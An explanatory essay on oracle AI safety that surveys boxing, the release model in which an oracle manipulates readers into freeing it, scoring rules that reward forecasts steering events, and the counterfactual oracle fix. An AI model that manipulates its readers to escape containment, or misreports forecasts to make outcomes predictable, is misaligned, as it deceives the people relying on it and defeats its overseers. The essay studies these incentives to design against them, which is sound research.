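# Why an oracle AI might have no reason to manipulate its readers, and when that argument fails

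## Answer-only AI and the ways an answer can change its reader

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that can only answer questions. It cannot move money or run programs on other machines. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. Writers on AI safety have discussed this design since the 2000s as a way to get useful work from a system that might be far more capable than its makers and whose goals they might have set badly.

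*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) starts from that second worry. A superintelligent system, one well beyond human ability, would have great power to shape the future according to its goals, which might be flawed. Researchers had found it harder than expected to make such goals safe in general, and limiting the system to answers looked like a smaller problem. The paper reviews physical confinement ("boxing"), ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, and the difficulty of programming a system to do nothing except answer. It also considers the risk that an oracle might exploit the psychological vulnerabilities of the people around it. According to the *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, the paper cautiously concludes that oracles are probably safer than systems left free to act.

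Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two designs that act in the world. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter, describes a "genie" as carrying out one high-level command and then waiting for the next, and a "sovereign" as acting on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Owners who intend to keep a genie under strong physical containment might do better to give it no means of acting on the world and ask it for blueprints instead. Bostrom does not treat the choice between designs as settled, however. An oracle that works exactly as intended can still serve a bad owner, and each design could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle differs little from a genie if people always build its blueprints.

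Some proponents went further and hoped that a system which only answers questions would need no goals at all. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, replied that such a system must still decide how to think, including which information to acquire and which of countless possible responses to give. Finding good answers among so many possibilities takes a powerful search for outputs that meet some standard. He says people overlook this because they don't notice the effort they put into answering a question like "what time is it?" The argument shows that an oracle needs a standard for its answers, but not that the standard includes what readers do afterwards. For example, Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle, and its standard for a correct sum doesn't involve the person pressing the keys.

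### Ability, influence and incentive

An oracle is useful only if somebody acts on its answers, so a useful oracle changes the world. *Influence* here means any effect an answer has on readers or events, intended or not. Suppose an oracle forecasts heavy traffic on a bridge, and drivers who read the forecast take another road. The forecast influenced them, even if the system had no representation of drivers. *Steering* means choosing an answer because of its effect on readers. Steering becomes *manipulation* when it works against the readers' interests or happens without their knowledge. A system has an *incentive* to steer when steering would raise its expected reward.

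Discussions of oracles often fail to distinguish whether an answer can influence its readers, whether it does, and whether the system gains from that influence. These questions need different evidence. Persuasion experiments measure the system's ability to influence readers. Finding out whether a particular answer influenced them requires comparing what they did with what they would have done without it. Whether the system has an incentive to influence them depends on how it earns its reward, which data about readers cannot show. A system can have the ability to persuade without the incentive, or vice versa.

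There is now substantial evidence of AI's ability to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader (a median of 14 minutes). Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI model, a human persuader or a control chat on a neutral topic, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The stronger human groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand.

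| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, relative to the control chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Conversations with the AI model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control, and conversations with professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

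The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the debaters vanished, although the debaters had by then trained for about eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

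Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new gift. This fading offers limited reassurance about an oracle, because a reader may act on its answer the same day, before the effect wears off. But an oracle that returns one short answer has much less opportunity to persuade than a chatbot that talks with someone for fifteen minutes.

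The experiments show that text from current systems can persuade people. They cannot show that a model has an incentive to persuade, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every model to do so and gave it a strategy that earlier research had found effective. Whether an oracle would produce such text unasked depends on what it would gain.

### The release model

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a very simple model of how an oracle could gain from its answers. The model assumes perfect boxing, so the system can affect the world only through its answers. A person asks a question, and the oracle selects one of the ordinary outputs, o1 to on, or a further output, e. The ordinary outputs lead to nothing further. Output e is an answer that eventually leads its readers to release the system, which might happen through trickery, bribery, blackmail or a subtler chain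 of events that the answer sets off.

A *reward* is the number that the system's design makes it maximise, and an *episode* is one question, its answer and the reward for that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke stipulate that release earns the highest possible reward and that every other result earns less. A reward-maximising oracle therefore selects e, the output that gets it released, whether people ask about a medical treatment or a share price.

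In this model e always works. If it could fail, the oracle would have to compare *expected* rewards, the averages of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that release is worth 1, an honest answer earns 0.9 on average, and a failed attempt at manipulation earns 0.5 because the answer was poor. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 0.9 only when p is above 0.8. Below that level the oracle answers honestly. Its incentive to manipulate therefore depends on how persuasive it is, and a long record of honest answers might mean only that it is not yet persuasive enough.

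This is a good reason to assume the worst about ability, as Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately do. Their own, related reason is that nobody knows how powerful future systems will be, how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions users will take. A design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one. As informal evidence that the danger is real, they point to role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out. The oracle player succeeded surprisingly often.

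The model assumes that a releasing answer, e, exists and that the system values release above everything else, so it provides no evidence that any actual system would try to escape. It is more useful for testing designs. If an oracle has no reason to select e even under these assumptions, its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to find e or on readers being too careful to fall for it.

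An oracle can gain more control over the world by steering its readers, and release is an extreme case of this. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect most oracles to have a motive to seek such control. A second gain, more modest and perhaps easier to overlook, is a more predictable outcome. A system rewarded for accuracy does better when events turn out the way it said, and its answer may help to bring that about. For example, a forecast that a share will rise can lead investors to bid up the price, which makes the forecast self-confirming. The system can gain this way within a single episode, from an answer that looks like an ordinary forecast, without escaping or being given any new power. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, is an attempt to remove both gains.

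### What counts as a consequence of an answer

Comparing the expected rewards of two answers requires a rule for what else changes when the answer changes. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has competing rules. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed everything the act doesn't affect. Under *functional decision theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory*, 2017), an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and chooses as if it were setting that output everywhere that anyone runs or predicts the procedure.

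Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, separates the two. A person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

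Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in place, so if q is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. It does not hold q fixed, because the prediction depends on the same procedure that the person is now carrying out. If that procedure leads to taking one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and the expected payoff is $990,000. If it leads to taking both, the expected payoff is $11,000.

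Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted action, however the person arrives at it, and that anyone can earn the reward by predictably taking one box. They add that a follower of causal decision theory would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction. The dispute remains open. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory and argues for taking both boxes in any version that people could stage, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is often wrong. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks could only work by simulating the person's thoughts. The person could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, so her choice might cause the prediction, and causal decision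 theory would then recommend one box.

For an oracle whose answers matter only through the people who read them, causal and functional decision theory recommend the same choice. Readers respond after the answer appears, so the answer causes their response, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the theories agree wherever events correlate with a choice only because the choice causes them. The theories can disagree when something else predicts the oracle's answer or runs a copy of the oracle. Causal decision theory would ordinarily treat the copy's answer as a fixed fact about the world, whereas functional decision theory would treat the two answers as a single choice. The rule for rewarding a system does not by itself determine which theory the system will follow.

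## Why rewarding accurate answers can reward steering

An obvious way to reward an oracle is to score its answers for accuracy. Forecasts suit this approach because people can check them against events. Since the 1950s, researchers have worked out how to score forecasts so that a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. Their proofs assume that the forecast does not affect the event. When people read an oracle's forecast and act on it, that assumption can fail, and the same scores can reward steering.

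### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a reward. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief, if the report does not affect the outcome. If every other report has a lower expected reward, the rule is *strictly proper*.

The best-known strictly proper rule charges the forecaster the squared error. Suppose the forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The error is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected error is

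p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Both sides expand to p − 2pq + q². The term (q − p)² is zero when the forecaster reports p and positive otherwise. The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so no choice of report changes it. Reporting p therefore gives the lowest expected error.

The term p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of the event itself. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a probability of 0.9, and even a perfect forecaster has an expected error this large. The proof treats the term as a constant, which is correct only if the report does not change p. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules assumes this. They trace an explicit statement of the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor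 the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for such a forecaster may not be proper for one that dislikes risk. This problem arises even when the forecast does not affect the outcome, as with weather forecasts.

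Training on past events avoids the problem of influence, because no forecast can change an event that is already over. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes language models trained to answer yes-or-no questions about news events that had already been resolved, with one of five strictly proper scoring rules as the reward. Honest forecasts had the best expected score under all five rules, yet the rules produced different forecasters, so the incentive alone did not determine what the models learned from a limited amount of training. Once in use, however, an oracle forecasts events that are still undecided, for people who may act on what they read.

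### When the forecast changes the event

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default.

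With a performative forecast, the fixed probability p becomes a function f(q), the probability of the event once people have read the forecast q. The expected squared error is now

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The forecaster can lower this by bringing its report closer to the resulting probability or by making the event less uncertain. A *self-confirming prediction*, or *fixed point*, is a forecast q for which f(q) = q, meaning that it is correct given that people have read it.

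Suppose an event has probability 0.7 if nobody reads a forecast, and probability 0.5q + 0.35 if people read the forecast q. Substituting the second probability into the formula gives an expected error of 0.35 − 0.2q. The error falls as q rises, so reporting q = 1 minimizes it.

| Report q | Probability after reading | Error from misreporting | Uncertainty of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
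| 0 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.2275 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.15 |

The only self-confirming report is 0.7, but it scores worse than a report of 1, which the forecaster knows to be false. By reporting 1, the forecaster loses 0.0225 for inaccuracy but raises the probability of the event to 0.85, which makes the event much easier to predict. The calculation is the same whether the event is a good harvest or a famine. If the original probability were 0.3 and readers responded equally strongly, the best report would be 0, which would lower the probability to 0.15.

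Other strictly proper scoring rules can create the same incentive as squared error. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) analyses a "drift" model in which reading a forecast moves the probability some fraction of the way towards it (one half in the example above). Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule the forecaster can gain by moving its report slightly away from the original probability, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The size of the distortion depends on the strength of the influence. If reading the forecast moved the probability only a tenth of the way, the best report under squared error would be 0.725, and the probability of the event would rise only from 0.7 to 0.7025.

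People sometimes react against a forecast. For example, a near-certain prediction that a candidate will win may lead her supporters to stay home. Chan models this as "reversion", in which extreme forecasts pull the event's probability towards one half, and finds that the forecaster then gains by understating the probability of a likely event.

Chan also considers fining forecasters who misreport. In the 0.7 example, an expected fine equal to the squared distance between the report and 0.7 lowers the best report from 1 to 0.8, and a fine ten times as large lowers it to 0.71. No finite fine of this form lowers it to 0.7. Chan's alternative, a constant reward combined with the fine, makes honesty optimal in his model. But he acknowledges that setting such a fine requires some knowledge of the true probability, and that it is unclear how anyone would impose it on an algorithm.

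Whether a system reports 1 or 0.7 also depends on how it arrives at its forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a *performatively optimal* predictor, which has the lowest expected error when the effect of its forecasts on outcomes is taken into account, from a *performatively stable* one, which has the lowest expected error on the outcomes that its own forecasts produce. In the example, 1 is optimal and 0.7 is stable. Suppose developers start with a forecast of 0.5, find that the event then happens 60% of the time, and retrain the system to say 0.6. The frequency rises to 65%, the next version says 0.65, and the forecasts approach 0.7. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable predictor if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the world does not respond too strongly to the forecasts.

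A stable predictor can still have high expected error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that seek stable predictors converge to the predictor with the highest expected error.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyze the problem more generally in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, written with oracle AI in mind. They count a report as honest if it is self-confirming, meaning it matches what the expert believes will happen after people have read it. They ask whether a strictly proper rule makes such a report the best one.

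A strictly proper scoring rule does not, in general, make a self-confirming forecast the highest-scoring report. For any such rule and any self-confirming forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a world in which that forecast is the only self-confirming one and another report scores higher. Such worlds are typical. If the response function f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability is zero that a best report which gives every outcome some chance is also self-confirming.

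In the 0.7 example, raising the report to 0.71 raises the probability of the event to 0.705. The misreport adds 0.000025 to the expected error, but the event also becomes more predictable, which removes 0.002025, or 81 times as much. Near a self-confirming report, the error added by misreporting grows with the square of the change in the report, while the error removed by making the event more predictable usually grows in proportion to the change. A small enough misreport therefore almost always lowers the expected error.

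The same reasoning limits how large the lie can be. Let L be the most the probability can change per unit change in the report. For squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most L times the report's distance from 0.5. With L = 0.5 and a report of 1, the limit is 0.25, and the actual gap in the example is 0.15. An oracle with very little influence over an event therefore has little to gain from misreporting it.

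Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on L can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. They consider such a rule impractical because the reward for accuracy varies enormously from one probability to another. A human expert paid this way could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2. An AI system trained this way might learn to predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. The researchers also show that rewards are this uneven under every rule with the same guarantee, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted gap between the best report and the honest one shrinks.

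With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can offer the guarantee. In the proof's counterexample, the expert moves its report among forecasts that would score equally well if true, while the actual probabilities move towards a distribution that is easier to predict. The gap that the designer must accept grows at least in proportion to L when L is small. This result matters more in practice than the one for two outcomes, because many of the questions people would put to an oracle have more than two possible answers.

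Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with squared error. For two outcomes and a straight-line response, the largest gap equalled the limit whenever the slope was 0.5 or less. For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and obtained results for 948. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.100 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. It depended somewhat more on where the self-confirming forecast lay than on the strength of the influence, and tended to be larger when that forecast was far from uniform. These results show that sizeable misreports are common in worlds where the forecast shapes the probabilities through a random matrix, but the figures are not estimates of how much any real oracle would gain.

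Another solution is to stop rewarding predictability. The expected error has one part for misreporting and another for the event's uncertainty, and Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the forecaster only for the first. Their method needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. With two outcomes y₁ and y₂, each equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, their formula reduces to the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q), whose average is (q − f(q))². In the 0.7 example, the average penalty is now 0.0225 for a report of 1 and zero for a report of 0.7. The method could work for a forecast about many similar patients, but not for one about a single election, which has only one outcome. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle instead restores the original assumption by scoring the oracle only when an erasure has hidden its answer from people.

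### Several self-confirming forecasts, or none

Even a perfectly honest oracle may have more than one honest forecast to choose from. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula chosen for the readers' response, three forecasts are self-confirming. If the AI publishes a 10%, 60% or 90% probability of a run, readers respond in a way that makes that probability correct.

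These forecasts have expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer the one that probably lets the bank survive to the one that probably ruins it. The 60% forecast never scores best under any strictly proper rule, because it lies between the other two and leaves more uncertainty. Honest forecasts also don't score best in this example. Under their formula, forecasting that a run is certain raises its probability to 94.6% and gives an expected error of 0.054, the lowest of any report.

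Stuart Armstrong's *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad* uses a company's bankruptcy as an example. Suppose, for illustration, that lenders renew a company's loans if the oracle gives it a 95% chance of survival and withdraw them if the oracle forecasts certain bankruptcy. With the loans, the company survives 95% of the time, and without them it always fails. Either forecast is therefore correct once the lenders have read it, but the forecast of survival has an expected squared error of 0.0475 and the forecast of bankruptcy has none. A truthful oracle that minimises its error would forecast bankruptcy and so cause it, regardless of how many people the company employed.

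Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* extends the worry to society as a whole. In the story, a forecasting system meant to maximise accuracy ends up interfering with the world. In the passages quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, stocks rise or fall because the system predicts they will, and many people vote on the basis of its predictions. One passage describes George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The story is an exaggerated thought experiment, but the same preference for reliable outcomes makes 1 the best report in the 0.7 example.

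The same collection quotes a mathematical analysis of election polls that reaches a similar conclusion. There is always at least one forecast that comes true after publication without changing who wins. There may be others that come true but do change who wins, and a pollster who cares only about being right has no reason to avoid them.

A record of accurate forecasts would not expose this kind of influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data they predict, even though no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes.

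Other forecasts make themselves false. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, its people repent, and the city survives. A *self-defeating* prediction can be useful, as the Ebola example in the collection of real-life examples suggests. In 2014, one projection put the number of cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. It turned out far too high, partly because it helped prompt the international response.

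Sometimes every possible forecast is self-defeating. If the probability of an event varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is self-confirming, but there may be none if a decision-maker acts only when the forecast crosses a sharp threshold. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%.

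No honest forecast exists here, but reporting exactly 70% scores best. That report leaves the patient without extra care and has an expected squared error of 0.13. Any higher report triggers the care and has an expected squared error of at least 0.41. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore report 70%, and nine in ten of these patients would die.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

The doctors would do better to ask how likely the patient is to die with extra care and how likely without it. Such *conditional forecasts* can have correct answers even when a single forecast has none. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen action, the probability of the outcome given that action does not depend on the forecast.

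But the forecaster can influence which action the doctors choose. Hudson illustrates this with an earlier example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to medicine. Treatment A cures half of the patients and treatment B cures a quarter. A *principal*, the person who makes the decision, asks an expert about both and picks the one with the higher forecast. If the expert reports honestly, the principal picks A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the expert says that A cures only 20%, the principal picks B, and the expected error is about 0.19. The expert gains because B's result is easier to predict than A's.

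The principal never discovers the lie, because nobody receives treatment A. The forecast for treatment B was accurate, so the expert's record looks perfect. The same thing can happen in intensive care. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of death with extra care and a 90% risk without it. The expected error of an accurate forecast is 0.16 with extra care and 0.09 without it. The expert can get the lower expected error by claiming that extra care is even more dangerous than going without it, so that the patient doesn't receive it.

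Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem has no solution for a single expert under a *symmetric* scoring rule, one that treats all outcomes alike, if the principal always takes the action that looks best. Others have proposed ways around this result. The principal can reward the expert according to how good the outcome is, but must then specify exactly what counts as good, which is one of the difficulties that oracles were supposed to avoid. The principal can also choose at random, giving every action some chance of being taken so that any forecast could be tested, but will then sometimes take terrible actions.

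Hudson's solution is to consult at least two experts and reward each one with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. When two experts both forecast honestly, each receives zero, whichever treatment the principal chooses. Moving the principal towards a more predictable treatment raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither expert gains.

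Suppose the principal judges each treatment by the most favourable forecast any expert gives for it. If one expert understates A at 20% while the other honestly says 50%, the principal still picks A. The dishonest expert has an expected error of 0.34 against the honest expert's 0.25, so it loses 0.09. If both experts understate A, the principal picks B and both score zero, but the joint lie is unstable because either expert could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no expert can gain by changing only its own report, the principal takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth. He also proves that among symmetric rules, only those of this zero-sum form achieve this, so developers are unlikely to arrive at the right incentives by accident.

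Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately let training account for each forecast's effect on the principal's choice. Models trained on ordinary accuracy became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum training, both accuracy across all actions and the principal's benefit kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. These results support the theory in a setting built to produce steering, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

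The guarantee's most demanding assumption is that all the experts know the true probabilities. If one expert understands treatment B much better than its rival, it can outscore the rival whenever the principal picks B, so it gains by steering her towards B. Demski's story gives an extreme example, in which the head of a company could bet against it in a prediction market and then ruin it. Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for future work, although he found no resulting dishonesty in experiments that included slightly different forecasts.

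The list of actions must also be detailed, because a forecast can still affect the outcome of a broadly described action. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal might lead her to order something cheap, so it can affect the outcome even after she has chosen the restaurant. Dividing the options more finely reduces this influence, and Hudson shows that the principal can search a very long list with few comparisons. The basic scheme gives only a weak incentive for honesty about actions that the principal does not take, so those forecasts may still be wrong. Finally, the experts must care only about their scores in this competition. If each also values something that the other can provide, the proof does not apply, because the scores no longer capture everything they stand to gain.

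## The counterfactual oracle and the argument that it has no reason to steer

Ordinary scoring rewards a forecaster for the same forecasts that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. When it answers, the oracle cannot tell whether anyone will read what it writes, so its best policy is to answer every question as if nobody will.

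### From question to reward

Operators could make an oracle safe by always switching it off before anyone saw its answer. Manipulation would then gain it nothing, but neither would a good answer, and nobody would learn anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the early shutdown and add a small chance that the answer goes to an automatic grader instead of to people. An episode has five steps:

1. A person asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
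2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which happens with a small, fixed probability.
4. If an erasure happens, people never see the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for F to take its final value, reads that value from a source chosen beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
5. If no erasure happens, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.

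The oracle must not be able to predict the random draw. If it knew that people would read its answer, it would expect zero reward whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to prefer a helpful answer to a harmful one. The draw comes after the oracle has answered. Similarly, in counterfactual oversight, a training method described in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, developers decide which cases to label only after the system has dealt with them.

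*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the procedure as a coin toss between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". In read mode the answer can change the world, but the reward is always zero. Nobody reads the answer in reward mode, where it determines the reward. The oracle therefore cannot influence the world when it has an incentive to do so.

People can usefully ask only questions that will have a result for the automatic grader to compare with the answer, even when nobody has seen the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, and showed how an advance commitment can widen the range of useful questions. In its example, funders who want to know which research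 team to support commit to picking two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently.

The design places no limit on the length of an answer, and one episode can cover many questions if the reward is the sum of their scores. The oracle can also choose what to forecast. If people want to know which of several outcomes is most likely and how probable it is, the oracle can name an outcome x and a probability o. After an erasure, its reward is 2o − o² if x happens and −o² if it doesn't. Its average reward is highest when o equals the true probability p of x, and that average is p². If three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming them earns an average of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first.

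### Why the unread value is the best answer

Let E be the erasure, and let I_E equal 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a proper scoring rule S, the reward is

R = I_E S(F, o).

Write 𝔼 for an expected value and ε for the probability of erasure. The oracle's expected reward for answering o is

𝔼(R | o) = ε 𝔼(S(F, o) | E, o).

Episodes in which people read the answer add nothing to this sum. The factor ε is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best, and the oracle should simply maximise its expected score in erased episodes. A proper scoring rule of the kind Armstrong and O'Rourke use is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports the expected value of F, here 𝔼(F | E, o). That value could in principle still depend on the answer. But after an erasure nobody reads the answer, so

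𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o,

and the best answer is o = 𝔼(F | E), the value to expect if nobody reads it.

The oracle also cannot gain by making F easier to predict, because an erased answer cannot change either the average or the variance of F.

In the earlier example, an event has probability 0.7 if nobody reads the forecast and 0.5q + 0.35 if people read the forecast q. An ordinary oracle minimises its error when people read the forecast (middle column), and a counterfactual oracle minimises its error when nobody does (right-hand column).

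| Report q | Expected squared error if people read it | Expected squared error if it is erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The best report is now 0.7 instead of 1. Publishing a report of 1 would still raise the event's probability to 0.85, but the oracle would gain nothing from the change.

The same reasoning applies to a message that would persuade its readers to release the system. In the earlier illustration, an honest answer earned 0.9 on average and a failed attempt at manipulation earned 0.5. Suppose the random device erases 1% of answers. The expected reward is then 0.009 for an honest answer and 0.005 for the manipulative message, because the grader scores the message as a poor answer and the readers it might persuade see it only after the episode has ended with zero reward. The message's chance of persuading them no longer affects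 its expected reward, so the conclusion holds for an oracle of any ability.

The calculation assumes that the oracle cannot change the probability of erasure. Under a rule that only gives penalties, such as minus the squared error, an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so, because it would then score zero instead of receiving a penalty.

A small ε slows the oracle's learning, because it learns only from erased answers. Wei Dai (2019) describes this form of training in the title of a post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. If ε is 1%, the oracle gets on average one training episode per hundred questions, and people don't get to read that answer.

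### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation in which the oracle had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the oracle's forecast, company i made a base profit of 26 − i, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people read the forecast, investors and customers responded to it, and the profit became 70% of the base profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a base profit of 6, a published forecast of 6 led to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

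The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company, its output was a profit forecast, and it trained only on erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke found that as the number of erasures grew, the mean squared error on erased forecasts fell to zero. The error on forecasts that people read did not fall to zero, because the network had learned to predict what profits would be without its forecasts.

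Under this rule, a network that has learned the base profits perfectly is still wrong by 30% of the base profit whenever people read its forecast. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error is about 19. For the company with a base profit of 6, an oracle trained to be right after publication would instead forecast 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, and its error would be zero. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate by the usual measure, but unlike the other oracle, it doesn't inflate the company's profit in order to be right.

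The experiment confirms that training on erased episodes alone can teach a network the unread values. It is weak evidence about steering, because the network only had to learn 26 numbers and its task didn't require it to represent readers or plan around them.

### What the unread value is worth to a reader

Because the two curves differ, the number that the counterfactual oracle gives may not be the number people want. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that this number describes the wrong world, because the oracle assumes that people won't read its answer, when the people asking know that they will.

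In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Without an answer, the probability is 40%. Under the formula he chose for the investors' response, announcing 40% lowers the probability to about 31%, so the counterfactual answer is no longer correct once they read it. An announcement of 10%, 80% or 90% would still be correct after they read it.

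Heitzig wants answers that remain correct after publication, but an oracle that picked one of those three numbers would be choosing the founder's future for her. He proposes that it instead report a range, set by a rule that leaves it no choice. If people never respond to a range more extremely than they would to the individual numbers in it, one version of the rule gives the interval from 10% to 40%. Its endpoints are the unread value and the self-confirming forecast the founder would reach if she started from that value and kept asking again after reading each answer. A more inclusive version covers all three self-confirming forecasts, so it doesn't favor any of them, but its range of 10% to 90% gives her very little information.

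The predictor proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the effect of people reading its predictions. It estimates what would follow if a given prediction were published, treating the publication as imposed from outside. If several predictions would come true if published, separate software chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

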